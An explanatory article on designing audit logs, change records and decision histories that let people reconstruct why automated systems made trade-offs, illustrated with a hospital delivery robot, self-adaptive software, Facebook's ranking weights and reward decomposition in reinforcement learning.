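# Audit Logs and Decision Histories for Explaining Automated Trade-offs in AI Systems

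## What an automated trade-off is and why it needs a record

Many automated systems have aims that conflict. A delivery robot should arrive quickly without hitting anything, and lending software should approve customers while avoiding defaults. Designers usually settle these conflicts in advance by choosing numbers that fix how much of one aim the system may give up for another. In some systems, those numbers change while the system runs. An audit log for such a system is a record that lets someone later work out what the system did, which aims it put first, who or what set that order, and whether they had permission to do so.

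An *objective* is something a system tries to increase or reduce, such as travel time, collisions or default losses. A *weight* is a number that sets how much an objective counts relative to the others. A *constraint* is a limit that an option must respect, however well it scores on the objectives. A *trade-off decision* selects an option that is worse than an available alternative on at least one objective.

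### A robot with three routes

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) studies an indoor delivery robot that has to arrive soon, avoid collisions and keep from intruding on people. The planner multiplies each plan's value for each objective by a positive weight, adds the results into a weighted sum, and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

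Suppose a robot of this kind carries supplies around a hospital. Its weights are 1 per minute of travel, 10 per expected collision and 1 per private area crossed. The expected number of collisions is a long-run average, so 0.4 means four collisions in every ten trips. The robot also has an urgent mode, which doubles the weight on time.

| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Private areas | Cost, ordinary mode | Cost, urgent mode |
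|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.4 | 2 | 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 | 10 + 4 + 2 = 16 |
| B | 8 | 0.1 | 1 | 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 | 16 + 1 + 1 = 18 |
| C | 12 | 0.02 | 0 | 12 + 0.2 + 0 = 12.2 | 24 + 0.2 + 0 = 24.2 |

In ordinary mode the robot takes B, which is a trade-off decision because B is three minutes slower than A and crosses a private area that C avoids. Any choice among these routes would be a trade-off, because each is worse than each of the others on at least one objective. Choosing B over a fourth route that took 9 minutes but otherwise matched B would not be a trade-off, because the robot would give up nothing.

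In urgent mode the robot takes A, although nothing in the building has changed. Urgent mode doubles the weight on each minute, but any weight above about 1.33 would be enough to switch the robot from B to A. In ordinary mode, a privacy weight above 3.2 per private area would make it take C. The weights therefore set a policy on how many minutes of delay a patient's privacy is worth, and some person or rule chose them.

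A constraint capping expected collisions at 0.2 per trip would have ruled out route A. The robot would then have stayed on route B in urgent mode, however heavily the hospital weighted time.

### What a bare log loses

Suppose the robot bumps into a visitor, and the log for the trip contains only "route A chosen". Urgent mode would explain that entry. So would porters clearing the trolleys from A's corridor, because A ranks ahead of B under the ordinary weights once its expected collisions fall below 0.3. A locked door on route B would also explain it, because A would then only have to rank ahead of C. In the first case, somebody changed the robot's priorities, perhaps without permission. In the other two, the robot applied its usual priorities to a changed building. The hospital would want to respond differently to these cases, but it cannot tell from this log which response is right.

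Adding entries to a log does not help if they lack the fields needed to check a rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) states this formally for software agents. If a required field is missing from every relevant step, the rule is undecidable, meaning an auditor can conclude neither compliance nor violation. For example, if a hospital allows only the nurse in charge to switch on urgent mode, an auditor cannot check that rule from a log that doesn't record who switched it on.

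Staff might not notice that the robot's priorities had shifted. Sukkerd and colleagues gave online participants a set of preferences, expressed as dollar costs, and showed them a robot's planned route with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. Participants then judged whether the plan was the best available. In half of the scenarios, the plan came from a robot with different priorities, and the odds of a correct answer were about 0.36 times the odds in the other half. For a typical participant who received no further explanation, the fitted coefficients imply roughly 68% correct when the priorities matched and 44% when they did not. Confidence did not differ measurably between the matched and mismatched cases. The participants were crowd workers applying preferences that were not their own, so experienced hospital staff might do better. But the participants could see the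 plan's figures, which a visitor in a corridor could not.

### Debugging logs, change records and decision records

Most software already produces logs. Developers write debugging logs to find faults, so they record whatever they think will help, such as error messages, timings and sensor readings. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that tools for tracking machine-learning experiments capture code versions, datasets and settings in fine detail, but often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why.

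A *change record* is the log entry that a system writes when its objectives, weights or constraints change. For the robot, it would show that the time weight went from 1 to 2 at 14:02 and who authorized the change. A *decision record* is the log entry for one decision, with its inputs, options, scores and outcome. For the robot, it would list the three routes, their figures, their costs and the choice of route A. A *decision history* is the linked sequence of change records and decision records over time.

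Much of a record's value comes from the links between its entries. If one entry gives the new weight and another says that the robot set off at 14:03, but nothing connects them, a reader can't tell whether the robot used that weight or one it had loaded a few minutes earlier. Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in a scenario in which a bank's chat assistant steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. The investigators need to know which model version was live, with which instructions and settings, and who approved them. In many organisations that information is scattered across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and email threads, so even if all of it exists, someone has to reconstruct the timeline by hand.

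### Traceability, explainability, auditability and accountability

People often use these four words as if they were interchangeable, and a system can have one without the next.

*Traceability* is the ability to follow an outcome back to the inputs, versions, rules and people that produced it. It can fail even when there are many records. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) describes a software pipeline that approved a release based on fourteen evidence records. The field identifying what was tested was empty in all fourteen, and the only identifier that remained was the same for two different releases.

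If the robot used a large neural network instead of a weighted sum, the hospital might know exactly which version of the network ran, on which sensor readings, and which technician installed it, yet nobody could say why the network ranked A above B. The robot would be traceable but not explainable, because *explainability* means that people can understand how a system works.

The original robot is easy to explain. Its screen might truthfully display that in urgent mode the three minutes saved outweigh the extra collision risk and the extra private area. But if the robot keeps no record, or keeps one in a file that anyone in the IT department can edit, an inspector who arrives a month later cannot check the explanation. The robot then lacks *auditability*, which means leaving enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to check conduct against a rule.

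A system can also be auditable without being transparent or explainable, so the four properties do not build on one another in a fixed order. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability independently of transparency and explainability. Good records could show an inspector that the neural-network robot entered a ward it should have avoided, or that an unauthorised person switched on urgent mode, even if the inspector did not understand the network.

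*Accountability* means that someone must answer for a decision and can face consequences for it. Tamper-proof records might prove that a technician left urgent mode on all weekend against the hospital's rules. But if nobody has the power to demand an explanation or order a remedy, no one is accountable, even though the robot is auditable. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys the scholarship on accountability and describes it as a process in which one party gives an account, another questions and debates it, and a judgment follows, possibly with a sanction. It also reports the political scientist Fox's conclusion that transparency does not necessarily generate accountability, because institutions need the capacity to demand answers and to sanction or compensate.

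The meaning of accountability is far from settled. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. Nian and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean an auditor's ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which follows fairly directly from their definition. The claim looks too strong under the fuller meaning, since a court could make a hospital pay for every collision whatever the log contained. But without evidence, the hospital could not defend itself or find out which of its staff or suppliers should answer for them in turn.

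### Who reads the records

An account has to suit the people who receive it. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the IEEE 7001-2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems sets five levels of transparency for each of five groups: users, certifiers, accident investigators, expert advisers in legal proceedings and the broader public. For the hospital robot, it is mostly enough to consider four readers.

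The affected person, perhaps the visitor it bumped into, asks why the robot came this way and whether it would have done so in ordinary mode. The operator asks whether the robot is still working to the priorities the hospital set. An investigator asks what sequence of events led to the collision, which may mean going back well before the trip. The regulator asks whether the hospital and its supplier kept to the rules on this trip and all the others.

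Giving everyone the full log would serve some of these readers badly. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, point out that too much information, or the wrong kind, can make a process opaque. They also object to placing the burden of understanding a model on the people subject to its decisions, who tend to care more about the purpose and outcome of the whole process.

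One question usually leads to another, and each may need a different piece of the history. In Cranefield and Oren's fictional earthquake scenario, a supply robot gives way to a rescue robot, takes another road, meets an unmapped obstacle and delivers its supplies hours late. The human operator asks why it did not request a fresh aerial survey. The robot's rules allowed one only for high-priority missions whose map was at least a day old, and this map was two hours old. The operator sees that the robot followed its rule, and changes the rule. To trace the delay to that rule, the operator needs the planned route, the other robot's task, the wording of the rule and the age of the map.

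### Where the idea comes from

These proposals draw on two earlier practices that preserve different things. The older is financial auditing. Cranefield and Oren mention state auditors in the Greek city states and Egyptian kingdoms. The practice had to adapt when bookkeeping moved onto computers. An IBM manual, *Document and Accounting Controls* (1963), gives the purpose of accounting controls as protecting company assets and creating "a satisfactory audit trail". The US Internal Revenue Service's *Rev. Proc. 64-12* (1964) set basic record requirements for taxpayers who kept their accounts on data-processing systems.

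*Security Audit Trail*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, includes a US Defense Department definition in which a reader can follow the trail from original transactions forward to reports, or from reports back to transactions. A decision history should also work in both directions. An investigator starts at the collision and works back to the change of weight, while a regulator may start at the change and look for every trip it affected. The trail only provides material for an audit. NIST's *Audit Trails* (1997) distinguishes the trail, which is a series of records, from auditing, which is the review and analysis of controls.

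The flight recorder came out of the investigations into the mid-1950s crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner. David Warren, a research scientist in Melbourne, thought a recording of the moments before a crash would be useful. In his own time, he built a prototype that stored up to four hours of speech along with instrument readings. As Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group recounts in *David Warren*, the authorities showed little interest until a British visitor saw a demonstration in 1958. After a crash at Mackay in Queensland in 1960, the inquiry judge strongly recommended recorders for all airliners, and Australia became the first country to make cockpit-voice recording compulsory.

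Between 2017 and 2021, several researchers applied the two practices to AI. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed the equivalent of a flight data recorder for robots. *Audit trail*, an entry in the design pattern catalogue of the Australian research agency CSIRO, lists that proposal alongside a 2020 design by Falco and Siegel for connected and automated vehicles and a 2021 article by Falco and colleagues on independent safety audits. It also lists two drawbacks, slower performance and more development work. The governance survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) repeats the aviation analogy but cautions that automatically collected evidence is an input to an audit, and that the audit needs its own authority and independence.

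Cobbe and colleagues widened the proposal in 2021, arguing for records of the whole process, from the commissioning of a system to the consequences of its use. They drew on English administrative law, under which courts review how public bodies reach decisions. Problems often originate outside the model, in its purpose or its designers' assumptions, and organisations may not think to write those down. For the hospital robot, people decided that urgent mode should double the weight on time and settled who could switch it on. They quite possibly did this in a meeting, and a recorder on board the robot would not have captured it.

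## Recording a change of objectives

The hospital robot has to write a change record whenever its priorities shift, even if nobody intended the shift. How hard this is depends mostly on what caused the shift.

### How software adapts while it runs

Engineers call software *self-adaptive* when it can keep meeting its goals in changing conditions with little or no human help. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) divides such software into two parts. The managed system does the work, such as carrying supplies down a corridor. The managing system monitors and adjusts it, usually in a repeating loop that Kephart and Chess described in 2003. The loop monitors the system and its surroundings, analyses whether anything needs to change, plans the best available change, and executes it. All four steps use a shared store of knowledge, which typically includes models of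 the system.

People normally supply the goals from outside the loop. Some designs express them as a weighted sum, like the robot's, and others as rules, such as a maximum share of lost data packets. The loop then changes how the system pursues its goals but not the goals themselves.

*RDMSim* (Samin, Garcia Paucar and colleagues, 2021) makes the distinction easier to see. This test system simulates an organisation that keeps copies of its data on 25 servers at different sites, with 300 possible links between them. The three objectives are reliability, low cost and fast writing. Extra links improve reliability, but bandwidth and writing time both grow in proportion to the number of links in use. The adaptation software can choose a sparse network with as few links as possible, or a redundant one with spare paths. The suggested targets are average bandwidth use of at most 40%, average writing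 time of at most 45%, and an average of at least 35% of links active (105 of the 300).

If some links fail and the software moves to the redundant network, it accepts higher costs to restore reliability. This trade-off belongs in a decision record because the targets have not changed. If an engineer lowers the reliability target from 35% to 25%, the system needs a change record, even if it keeps using the same network. Some designs adjust the goals automatically. Mahdavi Hezavehi mentions DYNAMICO, a reference model with separate feedback loops for the goals, the system and the monitoring. The goals loop is an obvious place for developers to attach the change log.

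### Five ways the priorities can shift

In the simplest case, a person edits the weights, as transplant authorities do when they revise how they score patients for donor organs. Saving the new value creates a log entry, and the editing software can record who saved it and ask for a reason. But an engineer may bypass that software and change the file directly, so the robot should compare its loaded weights with the last recorded ones before each trip. If they differ, the robot can add an entry and mark the author as unknown.

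A rule can also switch the system into another mode. The hospital approves the doubled time weight once, much as some regulators approve certain changes to medical devices in advance, and staff or software then turn it on whenever a condition holds. The robot writes one entry when the mode starts and another when it ends. The switch is easy to detect because the software has to check the condition anyway. The version of the rule is easier to overlook. If the hospital later changes urgent mode to triple the time weight, an entry that records only "urgent mode on" won't show whether the weight was doubled or tripled.

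Changes made by learning are harder to record. A learning system may update its own weights, or its *reward estimate* (its current guess at how good an outcome is), thousands of times a day, and an entry for every update would make the important ones hard to find. Recording only the updates above some minimum size would miss small updates that add up. Suppose the robot learns a new time weight in steps of 0.01, starting from 1. The thirty-fourth step takes the weight past 1.33 and moves the robot from route B to route A. The robot should therefore write an entry when the current weight differs from the last recorded one by more than the minimum, and also whenever an update changes which option would win on a fixed set of test cases.

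The new number alone isn't enough to explain what the system learned. Verena Klös of TU Berlin addressed this in a contribution to a 2019 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, published in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, eds., 2019). Klös describes a system that checks whether each of its adaptation rules had the expected effect and refines those that did not. For each refinement, Klös would log the old and new rules, whether the system learned from observation or simulation, and any evaluation results behind the change. For simulation, the log would also include the models used, because they keep changing, and the fitness function, the formula that scores candidate rules. The fitness function matters most for an audit because it contains the learner's own objectives.

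Someone may also switch a constraint on or relax it. The hospital might cap expected collisions at 0.2 per trip, which rules out route A. In ordinary mode the robot takes B with or without the cap, so if a technician removes the cap on Monday, the robot's route won't be affected until somebody turns on urgent mode. The system therefore has to log the setting itself. Software sometimes relaxes a constraint on its own because no option satisfies it. If routes B and C are both shut, the robot must either stop or exceed the cap. If it carries on, it should log that it dropped the constraint and why.

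Finally, the system's behaviour may shift even if nobody changes a setting, for example because porters start leaving trolleys in a corridor or a supplier updates the model that recognises people. RDMSim includes six roughly similar disturbance scenarios. In one of them, the sparse network starts losing data packets and the number of active links drops. The weights, targets and choice of network stay the same, but the organisation gets less reliability than it asked for. A log of settings would not record this change. Comparing software versions would reveal the supplier's update if the supplier reports versions honestly, but the hospital would have to monitor outcomes to detect the effect of the trolleys.

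### Choosing a threshold for outcomes

The hospital should track each objective separately, because a combined score can hide a shift between them. Under the robot's ordinary weights, a trip that takes one minute less but has 0.1 more expected collisions gets the same score as before.

The hospital then has to decide how large a difference should trigger an entry. Suppose the robot makes 200 trips a month on route B. At 0.1 collisions per trip, the hospital should expect about 20 collisions a month. If collisions happen independently of one another, the count will reach 30 by chance in about 2% of months, so a threshold of 30 would produce a false alarm roughly once in four years. But if the true collision rate rose by half, the count would reach 30 in only about 52% of months, and if it rose by a fifth, in about 13%. A threshold of 25 would catch the larger rise in about 84% of months, but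 would produce a false alarm every six months or so. Because choosing a threshold means trading the risk of missing real changes against the risk of needless investigations, the log should include the threshold and any change to it.

Samin and colleagues state their targets as averages, which smooth out noise but hide short failures. For example, a network with 45% of its links active for 80 time steps and 10% for the next 20 averages 38%, which meets the reliability target despite a serious outage.

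Slow drift can also go unnoticed. If the hospital compares each month only with the month before, a 3% monthly rise in collisions never looks unusual, though it adds up to more than 40% in a year. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) met a similar difficulty in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, when they studied Facebook's feed from outside using public reactions to 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organisations. Facebook announced in February 2021 that it would test showing people less news. Reactions per post began to fall, but the first statistically significant drop from one period to the next came in April 2022. By 2024 reactions had fallen by about 78%. Some of the changes may have been too small to detect individually, with only their cumulative effect visible against the level before 2021. A fixed baseline is therefore worth keeping alongside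 the monthly comparison.

Even a correct alarm does not identify the cause of a change. Talaga and colleagues also collected reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as sports leagues and shops. Those reactions rose over the same years, so a general loss of interest in Facebook is an unlikely explanation. Similarly, the hospital could compare its robot with one on another floor. However, a threshold cannot detect changes in an objective that nobody measures. The robot can count the private areas it crosses, but this count only approximates how much patients mind.

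### The fields of a change record

Whatever caused the change, a reader who wasn't there should be able to tell from the entry what changed and whether it was allowed. Here is the full entry for the robot's switch to urgent mode at 14:02, when a ward needed blood quickly.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | C-118, following C-117 |
| Old and new values | Time weight from 1 to 2 per minute; collision weight stays at 10 and privacy weight at 1; no constraints in force |
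| Trigger | Nurse in charge selected urgent mode |
| Evidence available | Ward 4's request for blood, received at 14:01; routes A, B and C all open; route figures as of 14:00 |
| Rule and person authorising it | Urgent-mode rule, version 3, approved by the hospital's transport committee; nurse in charge, by staff number |
| Scope | This robot, deliveries to Ward 4 only |
| Start | 14:02; planner confirmed that it had loaded the new weight before the next trip |
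| Expiry | 15:02, unless the nurse in charge ends it sooner |
| Expected effect | Route A instead of B from the next trip: 3 minutes faster, with 0.3 more expected collisions and one more private area per trip |
| Observed effect | Added at 15:02: two trips, both on route A, taking 5 and 6 minutes; one collision, on the 14:03 trip; four private areas crossed |
| Way back | Return time weight to 1; nurse in charge or duty technician may do this at any time |

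The entry number lets the decision record for the 14:03 trip refer to the exact weights in force. The entry lists two parties under authorisation because the committee decided what urgent mode does and the nurse decided to use it, and either could have exceeded their authority. The expiry time guards against someone turning the mode on for one delivery and forgetting to turn it off. The exact old and new values can also matter legally, because EU law imposes new duties when there is a "substantial modification" of some AI systems.

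Nobody can fill in the observed effect when the change happens. Some of the research that Mahdavi Hezavehi surveys treats the delay between starting an adaptation and seeing its results as a drawback in itself. The record therefore needs a review date, and the reviewer should add a note without altering the original text. In this case the later note settles little, because Route A's figures predict 0.8 collisions over two trips and there was one.

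Reversing the change can be harder than restoring a number. If the robot learns from its trips, an hour of urgent driving will have changed its estimates, and the hospital would need a copy of the model saved before 14:02 to undo that.

At the Dagstuhl seminar, Klös proposed a shorter list for the trace: the trigger (the goal that the system was failing to meet), the context, the chosen rule, the expected effect and the actual effect. The context is the current values for the system and its environment, which corresponds to the evidence field in the robot's entry. Klös's rules also specify when the expected effect should occur, so that the system can check whether it happened on time. The phrase "from the next trip" in the robot's entry follows this approach.

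The trace has no fields for who authorised the change, how far it extends, when it ends or how to reverse it. It was designed to let engineers ask why a system had adapted itself and what resulted, and it doesn't need those fields for that purpose because the system picks its own rule without anyone's permission. A hospital investigating a collision does need to check a nurse's permission.

Klös notes that the trigger of an adaptation may differ from its cause, a distinction that a form with a single trigger field would lose. Comparing many traces that led to the same adaptation may reveal the cause. For example, if urgent mode comes on every weekday just after two o'clock, the trigger each time is a nurse answering a ward's request, but the cause may be a blood bank that always delivers late.

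### Facebook's reaction weights

Facebook's changes to its news feed weights from 2017 are probably the best-documented re-weighting at scale. For each post that a user might see, the company predicts how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, reshare it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight set by staff, adds up the results and adjusts the total for how close the user is to the person posting. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* reconstructed this method from public descriptions and leaked documents. If a post has a 10% chance of a like, with a weight of 1, and a 1% chance of a substantial comment, with a weight of 30, the like adds 0.1 to the score and the comment adds 0.3. Because a machine-learning model supplies the probabilities, retraining it can also reorder the feed even if the weights don't change.

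Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports that Facebook developed these weights to reverse a fall in commenting and sharing, and that an internal note from December 2017 describes setting them in a little over a month. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and studied experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments. They settled on 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment. An interaction between strangers counted for 0.3 of its normal value.

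The weights on the emoji reactions then changed several times. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, give these values, measured in likes:

| Period | "Angry" | "Love" |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Nieman Lab (2021) quotes an employee who asked early on whether the fivefold weight would fill the feed with more controversial content than agreeable content. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and low-quality news. Staff proposed cutting the weight that year, but Facebook kept it, partly out of reluctance to treat some emotions as worth less than others. When Facebook finally cut it to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on the site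 did not fall. An entry in 2017 that listed more controversial content as a possible effect, with a date for checking it, might have shortened the three years before the cut, though managers had the evidence by 2019 and still held back.

The leaked documents contain much of what a change record would hold, but it is scattered across memos and message boards. In one internal note, Facebook employees propose removing a prediction about later reshares from the ranking of all content. They explain that the existing limit depended on software that often failed to recognise political content in high-risk countries, and they list the measures they will watch.

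The reasons for the larger change are less clear. In a memo anticipating press coverage, Facebook attributed the 2018 ranking change largely to research on meaningful contact with friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found in internal documents that the company was also worried that people were interacting less with the platform. Both reasons may be true, but they imply different tests of success. The second seems to have taken priority in April 2020, when an employee proposed ending a boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares. By the employee's account, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it materially reduced the company's interaction metric. That refusal is as informative to an auditor as any edit to the weights because it shows which objective came first, but a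 log of changes alone would omit it.

The weights also differed between countries. Metz reports that the new metric improved most of Facebook's measures in 2018 but reduced daily use among Android users in India, and that by September the company had identified 11 countries where it used a different balance with more video. A single worldwide entry for "the 2018 weights" would therefore be wrong for those countries. According to the documents, Facebook also made an emergency change immediately after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, cutting the maximum weight for live video from 600 to 60.

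Outsiders learned almost none of this from Facebook at the time. The company does not publish its weights, saying it fears this would help people game them. In 2017 it told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes", when they counted five times as much. The numbers came out in 2021 because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, took internal documents with her. Her lawyers disclosed them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and gave Congress redacted copies, which a group of 17 news organisations then obtained. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin later published 37 of the files on ranking in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.

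Leaked documents are a poor substitute for a log. Hagey and Horwitz report that an RSVP to an event was worth 30 points, while Metz gives 15, perhaps because they read different versions. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* includes a former employee's warning that outsiders easily misread posts written for colleagues. There are also fewer documents from after the first half of 2020, and the Knight First Amendment Institute could not establish whether there were major changes to the weights after that.

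Statistical analysis from outside the company would not have filled the gap. Talaga and colleagues found 11 points between 2016 and 2025 at which reactions to news on Facebook shifted, and compared them with a list of 399 company announcements. The January 2018 ranking change shows up about two months late. They could not match a shift in October 2022 to any event, and none of the 11 falls near September 2020, when Facebook stopped counting anger reactions in its ranking.

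## Recording each decision and explaining its trade-off

Change record C-118 shows that the hospital robot's time weight rose to 2 at 14:02. On a trip at 14:03, the robot bumped into a visitor. The decision record for that trip is needed to tell whether the new weight affected it, because that record lists the routes open to the robot and how each one scored.

### The fields of a decision record

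The last column gives a question that nobody could answer if the field were missing.

| Field | Entry for the 14:03 trip | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the software received them | Ward 4's request for blood, 14:01; route figures as of 14:00; all doors reported open | Did the robot choose badly, or choose well on wrong information? |
| Versions | Planner 5.2; weights from C-118 | Which software and which priorities produced the choice? |
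| Options considered | Routes A, B and C | Did the planner overlook a better route? |
| Options excluded, and by which constraint | None; no constraints in force | Did a missing route lose on its score, or never compete? |
| Value of each option on each objective | A: 5 minutes, 0.4 collisions, 2 private areas; B: 8, 0.1, 1; C: 12, 0.02, 0 | What did the robot give up, and for what? |
| Total cost | A 16; B 18; C 24.2 | How close was the decision, and did the planner apply the weights correctly? |
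| Choice | Route A | Did the robot take the route with the lowest cost? |
| Probability of the choice | 1 | Was this the usual choice in such a situation, or a rare random one? |
| Human action | None after C-118; nobody confirmed or overrode the route | Did the software or a person have the last word? |
| Outcome | Arrived 14:08; one collision; two private areas crossed | Over many trips, are the estimates accurate? |

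The recorded inputs should be the exact values the software received, which can differ from what people supplied. In *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020) worked with the UK's data protection regulator on a simulated loan company that recorded every step of its decisions. One applicant reported an annual income of 90,000 and "10+ years" in work, and had a credit score between 700 and 704. The model received the logarithm of the income (about 4.95), exactly 10 years in work and a score of 702. Someone with only the application form could not check what the model did with the applicant's information.

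The list of excluded options keeps investigators from misreading the totals. With expected collisions capped at 0.2, the planner would choose route B, with a total of 18, over route A, with a total of 16. Without a note that the cap ruled out A, an investigator would probably suspect a fault in the planner.

The probability of each choice matters for systems that sometimes try an option they rate below the best to improve their estimates. Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and Bencomo (2021), in *From a Series of (Un)fortunate Events to Global Explainability*, logged a simulated system that moves two airborne base stations to keep phone users connected. Each entry held the estimated value of all five possible moves. The researchers compared the chosen move with the highest-valued one and classed 3,605 of 40,000 choices, about 9%, as exploratory. That roughly matched the developers' setting,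 under which the system was to use its best estimate 90% of the time. The comparison can't detect a random choice that was also the best-rated move, so the log should also record whether the software picked at random. Analysts can also use the probability to estimate how a different policy would have performed.

A person can overrule the software. The simulated loan company automatically approves an application if the model estimates a default risk below 20%, rejects it if the estimate is above 50%, and sends the rest to a loan officer. For the applicant with an income of 90,000, the model estimated a 35% risk and recommended approval, but the officer (also simulated) rejected the loan. A log of only the model's output would show "approved", while a reader who saw only the final result could blame the model for the rejection.

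### From the record to an explanation

Suppose the visitor asks why the robot did not take route B. According to the record, B would have meant 0.3 fewer expected collisions and one fewer private area, but three more minutes. At 10 penalty points per collision and 1 per private area, B was better by 3 + 1 = 4 points on those two objectives. Its three extra minutes added three times the time weight to its penalty, so A beats B only when the time weight exceeds 4/3. The recorded weight was 2, so the delay added 6 points, and A won with a lower total penalty of 16 to B's 18.

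This is a *contrastive explanation*, which gives the reason a system chose one option rather than a named alternative. The hospital can also use the threshold of 4/3 to tell whether the nurse's switch to urgent mode changed the route, which it can't tell from the two totals alone. The switch did change the route, because the time weight before 14:02 was 1, which is below the threshold. If the weight had gone from 1.5 to 2, the robot would have taken A either way, and the hospital would have to look elsewhere for the cause of the trip.

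An explanation can accurately describe a decision that was based on a wrong figure. If trolleys had raised route A's real collision figure to 0.7 that afternoon, its cost should have been 19, and the planner should have chosen B even in urgent mode. The explanation from the record would still correctly describe why the planner chose A. The hospital would find the error only by comparing the recorded inputs with the state of the corridor.

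The visitor asked about B, but most people do not know which routes the robot rejected. With only three routes, a display could show them all. A planner that chooses every turn and speed has a vast number of possible plans, and storing them all would take a lot of space, so someone has to decide which alternatives to keep.

Sukkerd and colleagues use a program to select *non-dominated* plans, meaning plans that no other plan matches on every objective and beats on at least one. For each objective in turn, the program solves the planning problem again, requiring the new plan to improve on that objective by some minimum amount. It also gives that objective a small weight in the new problem, so that the solution meets the requirement while giving up as little as possible on the other objectives.

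For the 14:03 trip, suppose the program requires an alternative to have at least 0.3 fewer collisions. Routes B and C both qualify, and the program shows B because it does better on the remaining objectives. If the minimum improvement is 0.35 instead, only C qualifies, so the choice of minimum affects which alternative people see. No route is faster than A, so for travel time the program reports that five minutes is already the best available. Sukkerd and colleagues warn that a very small minimum improvement can produce plans too similar to be informative, and they allow the program to treat a larger one as a target that it may miss. The record should include the minimum, because a designer could choose one that makes the rejected plans look poor.

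The program then fills in a fixed pattern that states what the alternative would improve, what it would worsen, and that the improvement was not worth the loss. For the robot, the result is: "Route B would reduce expected collisions by 0.3 and avoid one private area, but it would take three minutes longer. The robot rejected it because those gains were not worth the delay." The pattern omits who decided what a delay is worth, but the hospital can use the link to C-118 to add that each minute counted double because the nurse in charge had switched on urgent mode.

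### Do people judge better with these explanations?

Sukkerd and colleagues tested these explanations in the experiment that showed how often people miss a mismatch between a robot's priorities and their own. Of 106 people recruited online, 99 gave valid answers. The 49 in the control group saw the plan and its figures. The other 50 also saw one to three alternatives with the contrastive text. Their odds of correctly judging whether the plan was the best available were 3.8 times those of the control group (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1), and their confidence rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4.

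The paper describes this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates the effect because 3.8 is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities. The fitted coefficients imply that a typical participant's accuracy rose from about 68% to 89% when the robot's priorities matched their own, and from 44% to 75% when they did not. The gain is still large, and it was larger when the priorities differed.

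It is less clear what produced the gain. Participants had a dollar price for each objective, so anyone who saw an alternative could add up its cost and compare it with the robot's plan. No group saw the alternatives without the sentences. The experiment is therefore good evidence for recording rejected options, but weaker evidence for any particular wording.

### Learned values and reward decomposition

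The hospital robot has figures for its routes before it sets off. Other systems use *reinforcement learning*, in which software receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to estimate the total future reward from each action, normally as a single number. If a learning robot valued route A at −16 and route B at −18, its log would show that it rated route A higher but not why.

*Reward decomposition* keeps a separate estimate of each action's value for each objective. The software adds these estimates to choose an action, and the log can store each one. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues explain a choice by subtracting one action's estimates from another's. Subtracting B's estimates from A's would give +6 for time, −3 for collisions and −1 for privacy.

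Some systems have ten or more types of reward, so the researchers also define a shorter explanation. It lists the chosen action's advantages, largest first, until their total exceeds that of all the disadvantages. It then lists the fewest disadvantages needed to show that every listed advantage was necessary, again starting with the largest. For the robot, the time advantage of 6 exceeds the combined disadvantages of 4, and collisions are the larger disadvantage, so the short explanation is that the time saved outweighed the added collision risk. This omits privacy, which may be the only part that matters to a patient on route A. The record should therefore keep all three differences, and any shortening should happen only in the display.

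A log can record the separate estimates accurately and still misdescribe the system, because some training methods produce estimates that rest on incompatible assumptions about later actions. An earlier method, HRA, trains each estimate as if its own objective will control every later action. A privacy estimate trained this way would assume that the robot considers only privacy from the next corner onwards, which it never does. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested HRA in a small grid world, where an agent standing just below a treasure kept moving into a wall until the game ended. Its gold estimate assumed that it would fetch gold elsewhere first, and its treasure estimate assumed that it would still get the treasure afterwards, but the agent did neither.

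Their own method updates every estimate by assuming that the next action will be the one with the highest combined value. They prove that the estimates converge to the correct ones when the software stores its values in a table. They do not prove this for neural networks, though the errors fell almost to zero in the grid world. The version field in a decision record should therefore identify the training method as well as the model.

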